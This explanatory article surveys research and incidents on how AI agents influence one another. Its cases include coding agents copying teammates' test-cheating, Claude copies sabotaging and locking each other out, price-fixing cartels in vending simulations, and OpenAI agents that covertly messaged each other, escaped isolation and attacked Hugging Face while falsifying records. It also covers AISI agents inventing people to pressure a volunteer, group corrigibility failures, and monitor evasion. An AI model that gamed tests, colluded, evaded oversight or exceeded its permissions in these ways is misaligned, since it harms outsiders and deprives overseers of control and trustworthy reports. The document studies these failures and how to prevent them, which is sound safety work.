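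The game of Chicken provides better evidence that models respond to predictions. Cobben and colleagues added text describing an exchange of messages or a binding contract. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, but both players crash if they receive the same forecast and act on it.

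A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the overall success rate by 31 points, more than any other addition. But the mediator existed only as text in the prompt, and the models may have followed its recommendations without understanding why doing so was in their interest.

### Whether agents copy a teammate's cheating

Agents can also affect one another when their rewards are independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave models programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent. About 80 per cent of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

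When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests was accepted. When this sentence was added to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

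Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison exaggerates the influence of teammates if some problems are easier to cheat on, because agents on those problems would both see more cheating and do more of it. Vaid addressed this by planting cheats in the record.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
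|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single planted cheat therefore had a large effect on all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating is permitted or by showing how to do it. Vaid tried to separate these effects by changing the labels. When agents read a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval matters, but most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. The example was useful even without approval, because no honest program could pass.

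The agents did not need to predict their teammates, because nothing a teammate did later would change their own result. They may have learned more about the grader than about each other. When Vaid presented the same accepted code as an agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on having a teammate.

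Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were still more likely to cheat later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The model's weights had not changed, so a new conversation removed most of the effect.

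Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but it reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. These figures depend on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, which accounted for a third of the network sessions.

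Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. Given the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the example of cheating was unlabelled, and 82 per cent did when the record marked it as accepted.

Cheating has also spread in less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an exploit that passed through a shared library of proofs. Influence is harder to measure in these settings. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, for example, agents that found cheating tips on a message board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents' records contained a cheat.

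### Agents with incompatible instructions

Agents have more reason to model one another when their goals conflict. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model working on one piece of server software. Anthropic told each copy to translate the software into a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

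The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed it was sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own code. Claude Opus 4.6 once planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. The plan depended on accurately predicting how the rival's program worked. The agents were wrong about their rivals' motives, since each rival was only following its own instructions.

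With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking out the others or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though some truces came only after one agent had locked out the rest. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions.

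The conflict arose because the instructions could not all be carried out. The instructions did not determine how far it escalated, because that differed between models. Telling the agents about one another at the start would help show how much of the aggression came from misreading the situation.

Anthropic tested partner modelling more directly with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener received no warning. The listener would make mistakes if it copied the reports, but could eventually identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

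More suspicion would not help in every setting. Unlike the listener, who needed to distrust a lone dissenter, groups of four agents in another test needed to trust one. They had to combine their private facts to find the better of two options, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

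Copies of a model can also behave alike without predicting one another. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a test with a shared job queue, agents flooded the system with requests, and one run produced 2.4 million requests but only 117 accepted jobs. The simulated fishing agents destroyed their stock in the same way.

This similarity makes collusion hard to interpret. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. They may have expected rivals to retaliate against a price cut, copied the prices on the board, or reached the same prices because they were the same model.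 Mixing different models would test the last explanation.

### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has run such mixed contests in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models manage vending machines for a year. In one version, several models compete at the same location. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in that version.

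The instructions encourage ruthless play. According to the profile *Andon Labs*, the prompt for a contest with Claude Mythos Preview told agents that they were competing and included a threat to shut down the less profitable ones. Agents that form a cartel under these conditions may be following the prompt as much as showing a general tendency to collude.

Comparing models under similar instructions shows more about the effect of training. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out a part of the previous model's training that covered business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the deception and power-seeking that earlier models had shown. Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, but less than its predecessors.

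Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that the new model was markedly more honest when working as an agent, but somewhat less robust in several settings, such as when an attacker hides instructions in material it reads. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training probably explains the drop in robustness. If so, teaching a model to expect hostile partners may have made it both harder to fool and more willing to deceive.

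The comparison can't establish this, because the two models may have differed in other ways. Opus 4.8 also earned much less in the simulation than earlier Opus models, so some of the decline in cartels could reflect weaker business skills. A better test would compare two models trained identically except for the component.

Later models did not continue the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids, ignoring refunds and breaking truces.

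Models from different companies also colluded, so similarity between copies can't be the only cause. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated prices by email under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have planned to undercut rivals that kept to the agreement, or made the offer sincerely and then gone back to maximising its own profit. Repeating the contest with rivals that visibly ignored the minimum price would help separate these explanations, since a plan to undercut them would no longer make sense.

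## Observations of deployed pricing systems and AI agents

An experiment can show that one agent's behaviour caused another's, but not that this happens outside the laboratory. Records of real prices and deployed agents can show that it does, but they seldom show why or how often, because firms were not randomly assigned to use pricing software and companies can report only the incidents they notice.

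The evidence is best for pricing, where researchers have both a simulation that isolates a mechanism and data from a real market.

### How pricing algorithms learn to punish a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profit. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round.

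An example with the same kind of market shows how such prices can last. Two sellers each pay €1 per unit and compete for 100 potential customers, who tend to choose the cheaper seller but may buy nothing.

| Round | Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | €1.47 | €1.47 | €22.3 | €22.3 |
| Both charge the price that is best for the pair | €1.93 | €1.93 | €33.8 | €33.8 |
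| The seller undercuts | €1.66 | €1.93 | €41.2 | €20.1 |

Undercutting gains the seller €7.4 in that round. If both then charge the competitive price for one round before returning to €1.93, the seller loses €11.5 in the punishment round. The price cut is therefore profitable only if the seller's discount factor is below 0.65.

Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms learned to respond to a price cut with a limited phase of punishment, followed by a gradual return to high prices. The result held when sellers had different costs or faced different demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

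The punishment matters because high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Learners can keep cooperating by mistake if they explore too little, as in the single-round dilemma described earlier. An algorithm that responds to a price cut by lowering its own price, and later raises it again, has learned something closer to tit-for-tat.

One objection is that the learning is too slow to matter. Q-learning sellers typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds before their prices settle. At one price change an hour, 100,000 rounds take more than 11 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but the algorithm would face rivals it had not trained with. In the tournaments between opponent-shaping methods, most pairs of different methods cooperated poorly. The simulation shows that independent algorithms can learn to collude, but it does not show whether competing firms' algorithms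 would.

### What happened at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between price and costs. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

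Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted which stations would adopt using decisions made at brand headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around any one station.

Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper gives these estimates:

| Market | Change in margins |
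|---|---|
| Stations with at least one local competitor | +9% after adoption |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the pricing software. This counts against the idea that the software simply forecast demand better, since a monopolist would profit from better forecasts too. The 28 per cent increase is in the margin, not the pump price, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would rise to about 10 cents.

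The inferred adoption dates are an obvious weakness. Randomly mislabelling stations could distort the size of a real effect but would not create one. It would be a worse problem if brands changed their whole strategy when they bought the software, because margins might then rise for other reasons, and using the headquarters decisions would not remove the error. The lack of an effect at monopoly stations makes this less likely, unless the new strategy applied only where there was competition.

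A bigger gap is that Assad and colleagues could see prices but not the rules that produced them. Stations may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulation. They may instead have used a fixed rule that matches any cut within minutes, which removes the reason to cut and requires no learning. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, suggest a third possibility in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: competitors may coordinate through a shared software supplier. All three are consistent with margins rising only when both stations adopt algorithmic pricing. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

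### Courts, laws and language models that set prices

Legal action has concentrated on companies that supply pricing software to competitors. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids using or distributing a pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade if the algorithm uses competitors' data.

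Neither measure deals directly with the sellers that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which shared no supplier and made no agreement. A ban on high prices that algorithms reach independently would also be hard to write, because competition normally requires sellers to watch their rivals and respond.

Pricing software can benefit customers too. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that the software makes rents follow market conditions more closely, which can lower rents in a downturn. He also cites theoretical models in which better forecasts tempt a cartel's members to undercut the agreed price when they expect high demand. The effect on prices may therefore differ between markets.

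The objection about slow learning may not apply to language models, since they need no training on the market they sell in. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that sellers run by GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Small changes in the wording of the sellers' instructions affected how high prices went. Like Anthropic's selling agents, described earlier, these sellers worked in a simulation, so the result doesn't show how language models affect prices in shops.

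### How OpenAI's agents organised themselves

The best-documented observations of language-model agents coordinating without permission come from 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for ways to pass their tests when they exchanged messages through an internal service, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

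Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, so some evidence of the intrusion comes from outside the company whose agents carried it out.

The messages had started two months earlier, in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to share it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI replaced the service in early July after the agents' activity had overloaded it. The replacement erased the messages, but OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand their significance. Agents in the next round of tests soon found another way to communicate.

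Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, then examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

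Some agents cited their peers as a reason. One wrote "peers doing it" to justify continuing, in reasoning that OpenAI presented at a conference and the Cooperative AI Foundation reproduced. Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model label the motives that 100 agents expressed as they joined, allowing more than one per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored the tests | 97 |
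| Finding solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared access or infrastructure | 66 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of the kind that trained agents showed in Overcooked. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, so that other agents could learn from the result. Many of these agents already expected to fail and had less to lose, and others gave in to pressure. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them.

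The group's members had worked out the answers that the tests required, but they also wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They spent days looking for a way round this check, which OpenAI was not running. Sharing information had spread the mistake instead of correcting it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) concludes from these incidents that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs and pursuing unauthorised ends.

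The logs have limits as evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found only forgeries that were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed better ones.

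### Whether training agents to work together contributed

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which are copies that handle parts of a task and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes the agents generalised from this training and came to treat collaboration as useful even without the tool.

OpenAI reviewed records from the research model's training and found that, in rare cases, agents had used improvised channels when the official tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

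This is agent-induced feedback, because notes that some agents left behind changed what others learned. The feedback doesn't establish that subagent training started the process. A stuck agent that finds another agent's note might learn to ask for help without having trained as a subagent. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the collaboration tool. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.

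The cause affects how much the incident should worry other developers. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that the incident would be more worrying if agents had learned unauthorised coordination as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks, because changing the subagent training might not remove that strategy.

Agents used the message board partly because of tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test but 93 per cent of those discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

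These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do the same. In later tests, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that its customers' agents use. The tests did not count how often deployed agents do this.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

A smaller incident involved models from two companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

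Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. They occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The nine runs with Mythos 5 are therefore not independent evidence about the model, because one agent's actions made similar behaviour easier for the next. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

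In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error does not fully explain the rule-breaking. AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

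Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but a group can lack a safety property that every member has. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept human correction.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. It does not know how much its action is worth. The human does know, but sometimes chooses badly. Suppose the agent's estimate of the value has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, with a normal distribution, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is. The agent prefers to wait when

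$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An agent waits when it is uncertain, because the human can prevent a harmful action, but not when it is confident enough to expect the losses from human error to outweigh the gains from advice.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each estimates its own campaign's value at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, both with a variance of 1. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40 per cent going to the first and 60 per cent to the second. With $\beta = 1$, the agents expect these payoffs:

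| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cancels its campaign, each agent prefers to wait, for a payoff of 0.49 rather than 0.48. Each is therefore corrigible on its own. If both are waiting, however, agent 1 gains 0.02 by launching. Agent 2 then does better to launch too, which raises its payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to bypass the human, although each expects a higher payoff if both wait.

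When the other campaign isn't running, agent 1 compares an expected value of 0.48 with a limit of 0.5, and waits for advice. Once the other campaign is running, agent 1's launch only moves 40 per cent of the budget from a campaign it rates poorly to one it rates well. The expected gain is 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48), or 0.384, and the variance falls to 0.32, which lowers the limit to 0.16. Because the expected gain has fallen much less than the uncertainty, it now exceeds the limit, and agent 1 launches without waiting for advice.

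Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues show that the result can fail with small departures from this condition. Suppose an agent values its own action at 0.4, and running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. When the other agent acts, the value of the first agent's action rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

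The failure occurs only if the human makes errors. If the human always chooses the best option, an agent never does worse by waiting for the human than by acting. The model also leaves out communication between agents and any chance to learn from what the others do. An earlier study, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), found particular cases in which a designer can make agents corrigible by choosing what they believe about the game and the human's rationality.

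The OpenAI incident doesn't confirm this theorem, because nobody has shown that its agents would have behaved well alone. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a clearer example of safety failing to carry over from individual agents to a group. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, hackers divided the work among several Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. Safeguards that checked each request separately didn't detect the overall purpose.

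### Seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the source of the division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, also identifies seven factors that can lead to these failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 summary, *New Report*, noted that most of them had not yet emerged in practice. The evidence above now includes at least a partial example of each.

| Risk factor | Example |
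|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent in AISI's tests hid who it was from a volunteer |
| Network effects | One shared service connected agents that OpenAI meant to isolate |
| Selection pressures | Training rewarded agents that used improvised channels |
| Destabilising dynamics | Hundreds of agents switched to the Hugging Face attack within hours |
| Commitment and trust | Agents developed ways to promise, veto and verify one another's messages |
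| Emergent agency | The group reached goals that a lone agent probably could not have |
| Multi-agent security | Hackers split a harmful task among agents |

The two agent incidents count mainly as collusion, because the agents cooperated against the interests of their testers and of outsiders. The higher petrol margins would also be collusion if the stations' software had learned to restrain competition, but the price data aren't enough to determine whether it had.

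### Training agents to cooperate without colluding

These cases are hard to prevent because collusion uses the same abilities as useful cooperation. For example, an algorithm that punishes a price cut is using the reciprocity that opponent-shaping methods are meant to teach, and an agent that passes on a discovery is doing what a good subagent should do.

Anderson warns that each way of training agents together has its own risk. Agents rewarded only for the group's success may defer to other agents too readily and abandon their own instructions. Agents rewarded for their share of the work may exaggerate their contributions, or hide them so that no other agent can claim credit. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit others. Anthropic suspected this had happened when Claude models formed cartels in the vending simulation.

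If the forbidden behaviour still brings a high reward, training agents against a monitor can teach them to hide it better. Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitor than for the agents, preferably one from a different family, because copies of one model may go wrong in the same circumstances.

OpenAI plans to train agents to resist messages from unverified channels. This could stop an agent from obeying a message from an unknown sender, but it would not stop agents that have verified one another from cheating. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, the agents on OpenAI's message board began signing messages cryptographically. The signatures helped them identify one another, but their work together was still unauthorised.
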